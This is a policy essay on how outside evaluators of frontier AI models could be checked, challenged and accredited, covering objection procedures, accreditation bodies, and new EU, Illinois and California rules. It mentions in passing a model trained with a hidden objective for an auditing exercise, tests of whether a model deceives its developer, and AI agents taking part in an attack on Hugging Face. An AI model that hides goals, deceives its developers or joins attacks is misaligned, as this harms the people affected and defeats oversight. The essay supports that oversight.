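Someone who doubts an AI evaluation can start with its published methods and the evaluator's AEF-1 checklist, if there is one. These are useful for finding an undisclosed job or a test that doesn't measure what its name suggests, but much less useful for finding mistakes in the results. METR's first estimate of what GPT-5.4 could do was about twice as high as its corrected one, and an outsider who saw only the first figure could not have known it was too high.

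Outsiders can also repeat the tests. They can do this properly for open-weight models, such as those from DeepSeek and Qwen, because they can download and keep the version the evaluator used. With a closed model, they depend on what the developer sells. The public version may have different safeguards from the one the evaluator tested, and the developer may have withdrawn it. If outsiders get a different result, the evaluator can blame those differences and may well be right. Outsiders couldn't repeat Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 at all without the reasoning records that OpenAI supplied.

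An evaluator that learns of a mistake may voluntarily correct it and publish both versions, as METR did with its review of Anthropic's February risk report. But the evaluator decides whether a complaint has merit, and evaluators that need a developer's goodwill may find it easier to correct a mistake that made the model look too dangerous than one that made it look too safe. Readers could check for this bias if evaluators kept a public log of correction requests, including the ones they refused.

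Employees know about problems that outsiders can't see. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, protects certain safety staff at developers who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. It isn't clear that an outside evaluator's staff would have the same protection. They would also need somewhere to complain if they thought a manager had softened a report to please a client. The natural place is an independent member of the evaluator's board, as long as the manager's friends don't dominate the board.

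Regulators can do the most, because some of them can demand evidence. Under Article 89 of the EU's AI Act, companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the European Commission's AI Office that the model's developer has broken the rules. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself in some circumstances and to request access to it. But these routes are for complaints about the developer, and a misleading evaluation isn't necessarily a breach by the developer whose model was evaluated. Companies could also hesitate to complain under Article 89, because they may depend on the developer for their products.

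### What AI evaluation could borrow

Much of the MSC's design could work for AI evaluations, but some of it needs changing because results appear late, models change quickly and much of the evidence is secret.

| Choice | MSC since 2025 | A version for AI evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may object | Participants in the assessment, including the fishery | Anyone who identifies a specific error, including the developer |
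| Against whom | The certifier | The evaluator |
| Evidence | Information the certifier already had | Any evidence about the model tested, including later evidence |
| Cost | A fee, with rare waivers | A fee that rises with the objector's income |
| Before whom | ASI, and sometimes an adjudicator | An adjudicator with a technical adviser |
| Test | Whether the certifier followed the process and justified its scores | Whether the evidence supports the published conclusion |
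| Remedy | Corrections, new conditions or no certificate | A correction attached to the report, and a new test if needed |

If AI evaluation adopted the MSC's rule that only those who took part in an assessment may object to it, nearly everyone would be excluded, since the public has no role in most evaluations. But if anyone could object, a developer with a large legal department could occupy a small evaluator for months by disputing every paragraph of a harsh report. A fee that rises with the objector's income would help only a little, because no plausible fee would deter a frontier developer. Limiting each objection to, say, three points would probably help more.

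The adjudicator could be a lawyer or retired judge with no history in AI, which avoids drawing on the same small pool of AI specialists. A technical adviser from a neighbouring field, such as statistics or computer security, could explain whether a disputed step made sense, but would miss subtle errors that only a specialist could recognise. The MSC's experience suggests that the adjudicator should also look at the conclusion as a whole, since a series of generous choices can produce a misleading result even if each is defensible.

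A fishery will still be there after an objection that takes eight months, but a developer may have replaced its model by then, so an objection could seldom block a release even if developers agreed to allow it. A permanent correction is still worth having because people use an evaluator's old reports to decide how far to trust its new ones. The evaluator could also invite objections to its methods before it runs the tests, when critics wouldn't need any secret evidence and a bad test would be easy to fix. For some tests, it would have to withhold the questions so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers.

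### When the complainant cannot see the evidence

Even under good rules, an objection can fail because the evidence is secret. METR thought much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment had several plausible interpretations. Suppose an economist thinks METR chose the wrong one. Under the MSC's old test, she would have to show that no reasonable assessor could have reached METR's conclusion on the evidence it had. She can't see the redacted evidence, so her objection would fail without anyone learning whether METR was right.

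The burden of proof could shift to the evaluator once an objector has given a specific reason for doubt. If the economist pointed out that METR's estimated speed-up fell from about 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models, METR would have to show the adjudicator in confidence why it still preferred the higher figure. The adjudicator could then publish a short ruling that the hidden evidence supported the conclusion, didn't support it or was too ambiguous to tell. Developers would have to accept this process in the access agreement, before anyone knew what the evaluator would find. If a developer refused to let the adjudicator see the evidence, the evaluator could state that no outsider had been able to check its conclusion.

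Confidential hearings are lopsided when only one side has seen the evidence. British courts deal with a similar problem in some national security cases by appointing special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret material and argue for a person who can't. They usually can't discuss the material with that person, which makes them less effective than an ordinary lawyer. An advocate in an AI evaluation would need technical knowledge but could be openly sceptical of both the developer and the evaluator, so critics whom nobody would accept as neutral assessors could do the job. A developer could reasonably refuse to show its training methods to a rival's employee, but it would have less reason to refuse an academic who had signed a confidentiality agreement and owned no shares in its competitors.

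Outsiders also can't object to a report that is never published. The MSC requires certifiers to publish a final draft report even when they recommend failing the fishery. AI developers, by contrast, had the right to withdraw silently from one of METR's 2026 reports and to veto another. If a developer keeps a report from appearing, outsiders can't tell that it's missing. Evaluators could reduce this problem by announcing each assessment when it begins, with its subject and expected date, so that people would know to ask about it if nothing appeared.

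## Who could accredit AI evaluators, and where more of them would come from

Somebody has to decide which evaluators qualify for a lottery, and an adjudicator's ruling has little force if nobody can stop a bad evaluator from working. An accreditation body would do both. Shea Brown, founder of the AI assurance firm BABL AI, would set up accreditation first because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate", according to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*. Fathom campaigns for governments to license independent assessors of AI.

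### What the law requires in late 2026

In the EU, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer whose model may pose systemic risks must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or it searched early and found nobody qualified. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that the code also calls for developers to give outside evaluators free access to these models.

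The effect of the second exception depends on how "qualified" is defined. If the European Commission's planned scoring system is so strict that few evaluators pass, developers may be able to release more models without outside assessment.

Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first American state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The requirement takes effect in January 2028. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor can also see unredacted versions of the safety documents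 the developer publishes. By contrast, METR saw the private version of Anthropic's risk report only because Anthropic agreed.

The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but Brown calls AI testing "still the Wild West". The first auditors will probably have to choose their own standard and defend the choice.

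California's governor signed two laws on 9 September. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write rules for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may charge the company they assess a market rate but can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them, and consider conflicts of interest, misleading reports and weak cybersecurity as grounds for suspension.

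The second law covers auditors more broadly. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit needed to comply with state law must join a public register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove offenders. Together, the laws create a register with basic rules of conduct and, above it, a designation for proven experts. But SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire designated organisations, so the designation won't create much work for them.

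AB 1405 was weakened in the legislature. An early version barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars them from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the company only during the audit, and has a general ban on ties that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. The ban on negotiating would have covered the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic, had the work been an audit under this law. But an auditor could still open talks with the developer the day after an audit ended and start work there within days.

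Other states have been more tentative. Virginia ordered a study of independent verification in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

In Washington, the main proposals differ on whether evaluators need a licence. A Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June. The draft would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre, license organisations to oversee frontier models. If a model posed an imminent threat, a licensed organisation would tell the US Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene. The draft would also override certain state AI laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

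Anthropic's position on licensing evaluators seems to have changed within months. In June it called for compulsory independent tests of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations (Quartz, 2026), and Fathom lists licensing among the company's proposals for developing the field. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to be licensed. OpenAI's June plan was looser than Anthropic's framework from the same month. According to Fathom, developers would hire their own auditors and CAISI would set only the audit method.

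In September's White House accord, developers pledged to use evaluators. This adds to the demand for them but doesn't establish who qualifies as one.

Britain has so far preferred voluntary measures. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The government plans to start with a code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, which could later support professional certification.

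### Five possible accreditors

The table compares the bodies that could decide who is fit to evaluate frontier models.

| Accreditor | Who appoints it | Who pays | Strongest sanction | Whom it would depend on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators' association | Member evaluators | Members and donors | Expulsion | Its best-known members |
| Developers' association | Developers | Developers | Loss of work with its members | Developers |
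| National accreditation body | Its own board, usually with government recognition | Fees from assessors | Withdrawal of accreditation | Governments and the writers of ISO standards |
| Government agency | Elected politicians | Taxpayers and registration fees | A legal ban on working | The government of the day |
| Audit oversight board | One or more governments | Compulsory fees or a mix of sources | Fines and loss of accreditation | The governments that appoint it |

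The AI Evaluator Forum knows the work better than any other candidate and already has a standard. But it has only twelve members, so they would be judging close colleagues in most decisions, and the forum would lose much of its standing if it expelled METR. It could give outsiders a majority on an accreditation panel, but members who disliked the panel's decisions could still leave and keep working as evaluators.

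If the Frontier Model Forum accredited evaluators, its member developers would be choosing their own assessors as a group. The Forum is better suited to publishing the security measures an evaluator needs before a developer can safely share an unreleased model. Evaluators could then meet one list of requirements instead of a separate list for each developer.

National accreditation bodies such as UKAS and ANAB are the least dependent on AI. Their fees come from thousands of laboratories and certifiers in other industries, so losing one AI evaluator would barely affect their income. They can also apply ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers, including what auditors must know before they examine a company under ISO/IEC 42001. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, wants California to build on international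 accreditation of this kind instead of creating its own.

A certifier that meets ISO/IEC 42006 can judge whether a developer manages its AI work properly, but meeting the standard doesn't show that the certifier can find out whether a model would help somebody attack a power grid. Testing laboratories work under another standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which requires them to show that their methods are valid and to estimate the uncertainty of their results. A laboratory that measures lead in paint can do this with reference samples. But building AI tests that reliably measure what assessors want "remains notoriously difficult," according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). National bodies could probably accredit an evaluator soon for a few well-understood automated tests, but not for investigating whether a model deceives its developer.

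A government agency can give accreditation legal force, but it also exposes accreditation to political pressure. CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). This doesn't prove that anyone has interfered with a test, but even the possibility is a problem for an accreditor, because an evaluator about to criticise a company the White House favours would have to worry about losing its licence.

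The Federation of American Scientists expects recent Supreme Court decisions to erode the neutrality of federal agencies. It nevertheless proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and help finance new entrants. Having private auditors carry out the tests would offer some protection, because a politician who wanted a particular result would have to influence them. But the clearinghouse would decide who could work as an auditor and which developers they audited, so political pressure on it could still affect the reports. The fees that finance the auditors would also be voluntary, so developers could presumably stop paying them.

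Brundage and colleagues prefer a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit companies listed on the stock market, and it can fine them or bar them from the work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the market, appoints its board and approves its budget. Compulsory fees, mostly from listed companies, pay for it. The idea of an AI equivalent predates the many current bills. *Financial assurance*, published by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, lists suggestions drawn from public comments, including oversight boards that would train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest.

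Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit that would accredit AI auditors, fine them and refer serious violations for enforcement. A government would give final approval to its standards. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, and funding would come from varied sources, to prevent any one government from capturing the nonprofit. People from outside both AI and auditing would hold a significant share of the board seats. The nonprofit could pay more than a government agency does, which would help it compete with developers for staff.

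This is the best of the five designs in principle, mainly because it combines real sanctions with protection against dependence on a single funder. It is also the hardest to create, because several governments would have to agree on a board while their own companies compete, and a government that appoints board members can threaten to leave. The American model isn't secure either. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to fold the PCAOB into the SEC, though the plan failed in the Senate.

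The body would also need inspectors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that it check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with equal access. This is a demanding test, but it requires a second team. In a field of 200 qualified people, an oversight body with 20 specialist inspectors would employ a tenth of them, and repeat audits would occupy others.

Governments could start accrediting evaluators sooner by dividing the job between two organisations. A national accreditation body could check an evaluator's finances, conflict records and quality system, which requires little knowledge of AI. Specialists from several governments' AI institutes could judge the evaluator's tests. A developer that wanted a friendly evaluator accredited would then have to influence two separately funded organisations. Evaluators would have to apply twice, which would burden the smallest ones most.

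### Would early licensing protect incumbents?

The Business Software Alliance told California's legislature that state designation was premature. It argued that AI assurance is still developing, and that approving auditors now could favour particular methods and benchmarks before anyone knows which are best. This worry is reasonable, because a rule based on current practice will suit the people who established that practice, and they may defend the rule long after somebody has found a better test.

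In the same letter, the alliance complains that SB 813 has too few minimum qualifications. The bill doesn't require applicants to have a minimum amount of experience, a record of comparable work or accreditation under a recognised framework. But requiring a record of comparable work would protect incumbents far more than anything in the law, because only a few organisations have ever assessed a frontier developer. The alliance can fairly say that it wants no state scheme at all, but a scheme that followed its advice on qualifications would be harder for newcomers to enter.

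The alliance lists OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY among its members. OpenAI broke with it and supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI may sincerely believe in auditing, but a developer on good terms with the current evaluators also loses little if the state approves them.

Some parts of the California laws favour established firms. The agency must set annual registration fees, and it expected an earlier version of AB 1405 to cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 100 auditors had to cover that sum, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000, which an accounting firm could easily afford but a university laboratory could not. The legislature could use other money to keep fees down. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are also exempt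 from some of the reporting and independence rules. The working groups that advise on criteria under SB 813 must include engineers from competing AI companies, as well as safety experts.

Supporters of licensing have interests too. The California Legislature's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of SB 813, names Fathom as the bill's source.

The best reply from supporters of accreditation is that the market already protects incumbents. Fathom describes a field that runs on reputation and personal networks, where a large company looking for an AI evaluator calls one of a few familiar names. Accreditation would give an unknown team a way to prove itself without connections. The think tank interface adds that the EU required yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms before there was a mature profession to do them. This precedent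 supports both sides, because the audits did take place, but most of the early ones went to large accounting firms, which had the staff and the client relationships.

Whether accreditation helps newcomers depends on what it tests. A requirement for five years of frontier assessments would exclude them, but they could pass a practical exam. The accreditor could give applicants a model with planted faults and count how many they found and how many false alarms they raised. In a similar exercise run by Anthropic's researchers in 2025, three of four teams uncovered a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. The fourth team had much less access to the model, so an exam would have to give every applicant the same access and tools. It would also need new faults each time, or applicants would learn the answers.

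### Where more evaluators could come from

Most of Britain's 524 AI assurance firms serve ordinary business uses of AI, so the reserve of assessors for frontier models is probably smaller than the total. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) found few outside organisations for frontier models. *Innovation and the AI Assurance Marketplace*, Fathom's account of a briefing in Congress, calls the whole field "dramatically under-resourced".

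Government institutes can train people on models that outsiders rarely see. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, has a guide for new evaluators called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Its recommendations, which a competent statistician could learn fairly quickly, include stating exactly what a test should measure, checking public benchmarks for questions that models may have seen in training, and comparing automatic grades with human ones on a sample.

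But the guide covers only the easiest part of the job. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and the interpretation of results. Frontier assessments need these skills most, and people seem to learn them mainly by working beside someone who has them. An institute could take trainees from universities and small firms for a year and then send them back. They would return with new ties to the government, and some to developers, because institutes recruit from companies and depend on them for access. Britain's institute, for instance, hired Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher, to lead its research.

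**Audit, consulting and testing firms** could add staff fastest. Their people know how to keep evidence, challenge a manager's account and sign an opinion that they may have to defend in court. Fathom argues that the assurance profession and specialists in how AI fails each have only part of what the field needs. Brown has written that assurance professionals and AI policy experts have yet to engage fully with each other's work. UL Solutions, an American company that tests products such as toasters and batteries, has long experience with repeatable tests, but a language model may not behave the same way each time it is tested.

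Big firms can usually survive losing one client, so they depend less on assessment fees than a nonprofit of 35 people does, but their other business can create conflicts of interest. Accenture evaluates Anthropic's models, and in December 2025 the two companies also announced a joint business group under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train to use Claude. A harsh assessment could hurt both companies' sales. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would bar a developer from having other significant business with its evaluator, and this partnership looks like a clear example of such business. A testing company with no AI products to sell would be a safer choice, provided it didn't also certify the developer's devices or data centres.

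**Academic groups** are the largest untapped source of technical skill, and Brundage and colleagues recommend training professors, postdocs and graduate students as auditors. Universities pay professors' salaries, so a professor can keep her job even if she displeases a developer. Her students are less secure, since many hope to work at a frontier developer after graduating. Research groups may also rely on free computing from developers. Confidentiality is another obstacle, because a student who spends a year on an assessment and can't publish the results has little evidence of her work. Universities could count a confidential report towards a degree if the examiners signed the same confidentiality agreement.

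Some evaluations can't be done without free computing. METR used about $400,000 of credits to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI provided the credits free, and that METR used a model from the same family as one in the attack. Few universities could have paid for that much computing. The EU code's free access helps, and a published allowance for every qualified team would be fairer than credits that a developer grants case by case.

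**Joint teams** could combine these skills without waiting for anyone to master them all. An accounting firm might keep the records and check conflicts, a university group might design the tests, and an AI specialist might lead the investigation. Brundage and colleagues warn that accountability can get lost between organisations. If the team misses a fault, each member can blame another. One lead organisation should therefore sign the whole report, and each of the others should sign its own part. The lead shouldn't be free to drop a partner during an assessment, because the partner would then depend on it much as an evaluator depends on a developer.

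An experienced evaluator could supervise a new evaluator's first assessments by reviewing the test plan, attending some of the interviews and rechecking a sample of results. This teaches judgement, which no written guide can do, but it gives the supervisor power over a future competitor. It also passes on habits, so a field trained only by METR would share METR's blind spots. Supervision would work better if two evaluators took turns supervising and neither had a vote on accreditation. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to Stan, and some of them might also be able to supervise.

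**Tiered accreditation** would let people start assessing AI before they are qualified to do every part of an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with extra endorsements for fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and alignment. An organisation would earn accreditation through its qualified staff and its quality controls. People without the qualification could still take limited roles, such as technical analysis. For example, a virologist could help judge a model's answers about pathogens without learning how to audit a company. Lower tiers would bring in people with fewer ties to AI, but a developer might hire a low-tier team and advertise the result as a full audit, so reports would have to state the tier on the first page.

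**Legal protection** costs little and could immediately allow more people to evaluate AI systems. Honest testing can look like misuse under developers' terms of service, so a researcher who tries to break a safeguard may lose their account or be sued. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours, which would protect people who test in good faith, handle sensitive information properly and report flaws responsibly. Developers could promise this in their own terms without waiting for a law. Fathom reports that Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, has called legal protection for evaluators one of the most useful things legislation could provide.

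Evaluators also worry about being held liable for reports that turn out to be wrong. A firm with fees of $500,000 can't accept responsibility for a billion-dollar accident, and may sensibly refuse to assess the most dangerous models. But a safe harbour from liability that protected even evaluators that skipped half their tests would encourage careless work. Brundage and colleagues would make protection conditional on following good practice and ensure that at least one of the developer and the auditor is always liable. Brown wants insurance designed for AI auditors, which might cover honest mistakes once insurers have enough experience to price it.

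### Strict entry first, or provisional accreditation

Suppose five developers each need two assessments a year, each of a different model with one serious fault. Only three evaluators meet a strict standard, and each can do two assessments a year. If the law admits nobody else, they assess six models and four go unassessed. If they find the fault 80 percent of the time, they find 4.8 faults on average and mistakenly clear 1.2 models.

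Now suppose the accreditor also admits six newcomers provisionally. Each does one assessment a year under supervision and finds the fault 65 percent of the time. Supervising them takes as much time as two full assessments, so the experienced evaluators do only four of their own. Together, the two groups assess all ten models.

| Invented example | Strict entry | Provisional accreditation |
| --- | --- | --- |
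| Assessments in the first year | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Faults found | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| Models mistakenly cleared | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Full evaluators after two years | 3 | 7 |

The last row assumes that four of the six newcomers reach the full standard within two years and the other two leave. Under strict entry, the number of accredited evaluators stays at three if candidates need experience that only accredited evaluators can get. Those three could hire and train more staff, but the field would still have only three management teams and three sets of donors or clients.

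Provisional accreditation finds 2.3 more faults than strict entry in the first year, but mistakenly clears 1.7 more models. It is the better choice unless a false all-clear does more than about 1.35 times as much harm as finding a fault does good. It could do that much harm, because a developer might release a model it would otherwise have held back and cite the report as justification. The accreditor can reduce this danger by keeping newcomers away from the riskiest models and requiring clear labels on their reports. If newcomers found the fault less than about 27 percent of the time, provisional accreditation would find fewer faults than strict entry and have no advantage in the first year.

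A shortage of evaluators also makes them harder to discipline. An accreditor with three evaluators loses a third of its capacity when it suspends one, so it will be tempted to settle for a warning. Under the EU code, a suspension could even let a developer say that it had found no qualified evaluator. Suspending an evaluator is easier when the accreditor has nine.

Strict entry does make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient evaluator when the law requires an audit. If only three evaluators qualify, one that gives bad news may still get hired again. Provisional accreditation adds six organisations that badly need clients and a reputation. Short and colleagues' warning about competition applies especially to them, so an outside body should assign their first assessments.

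From the first day, newcomers should also disclose all past employers, shares, donors, free credits and other business with developers. A newcomer with a declared tie to one developer could evaluate another developer's model, or do technical analysis while someone else draws the conclusions.

Provisional status could become permanent. When the two years are up, the accreditor will need evaluators for its assessments, and extending the status of those who almost meet the standard will seem harmless. FSC took nine years to move from its first accreditations to a separate accreditation company. AI evaluation could tighten its rules faster if provisional accreditation could not be renewed and lapsed unless the evaluator passed a full review. An evaluator that failed could still join another organisation's team.

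Illinois developers will need an auditor starting in January 2028. California's designation rules are due that same month, but its register may open as much as a year later. The first compulsory audits may therefore go to whoever is available, giving those auditors a track record that later applicants will lack. California could avoid this by opening its register early and using it for provisional accreditation, which current law neither requires nor clearly provides for.

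Rules that exclude few people could come first, including disclosure, safe harbours and a ban on fees that depend on results. The accreditor's independence should also come early, because its board can include judges, accountants and safety engineers who have never worked in AI. Assigned evaluators, cooling-off periods and limits on shares could follow as the pool of evaluators grows. A long record of independent work is the hardest requirement to time, because nobody can meet it until the field has existed for a while.

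Each step could take effect on a fixed date or once enough evaluators have full accreditation. A fixed date is easier to plan for but may arrive while there are still too few evaluators. Waiting for a set number fits the supply better, but it gives evaluators that would fail the stricter rule a reason to keep others out. If seven evaluators have full accreditation and the rules tighten at eight, some of the seven may look for faults in the eighth application to delay the change. The rule could take effect at eight evaluators or after four years, whichever comes first, so that blocking newcomers could not postpone it indefinitely.
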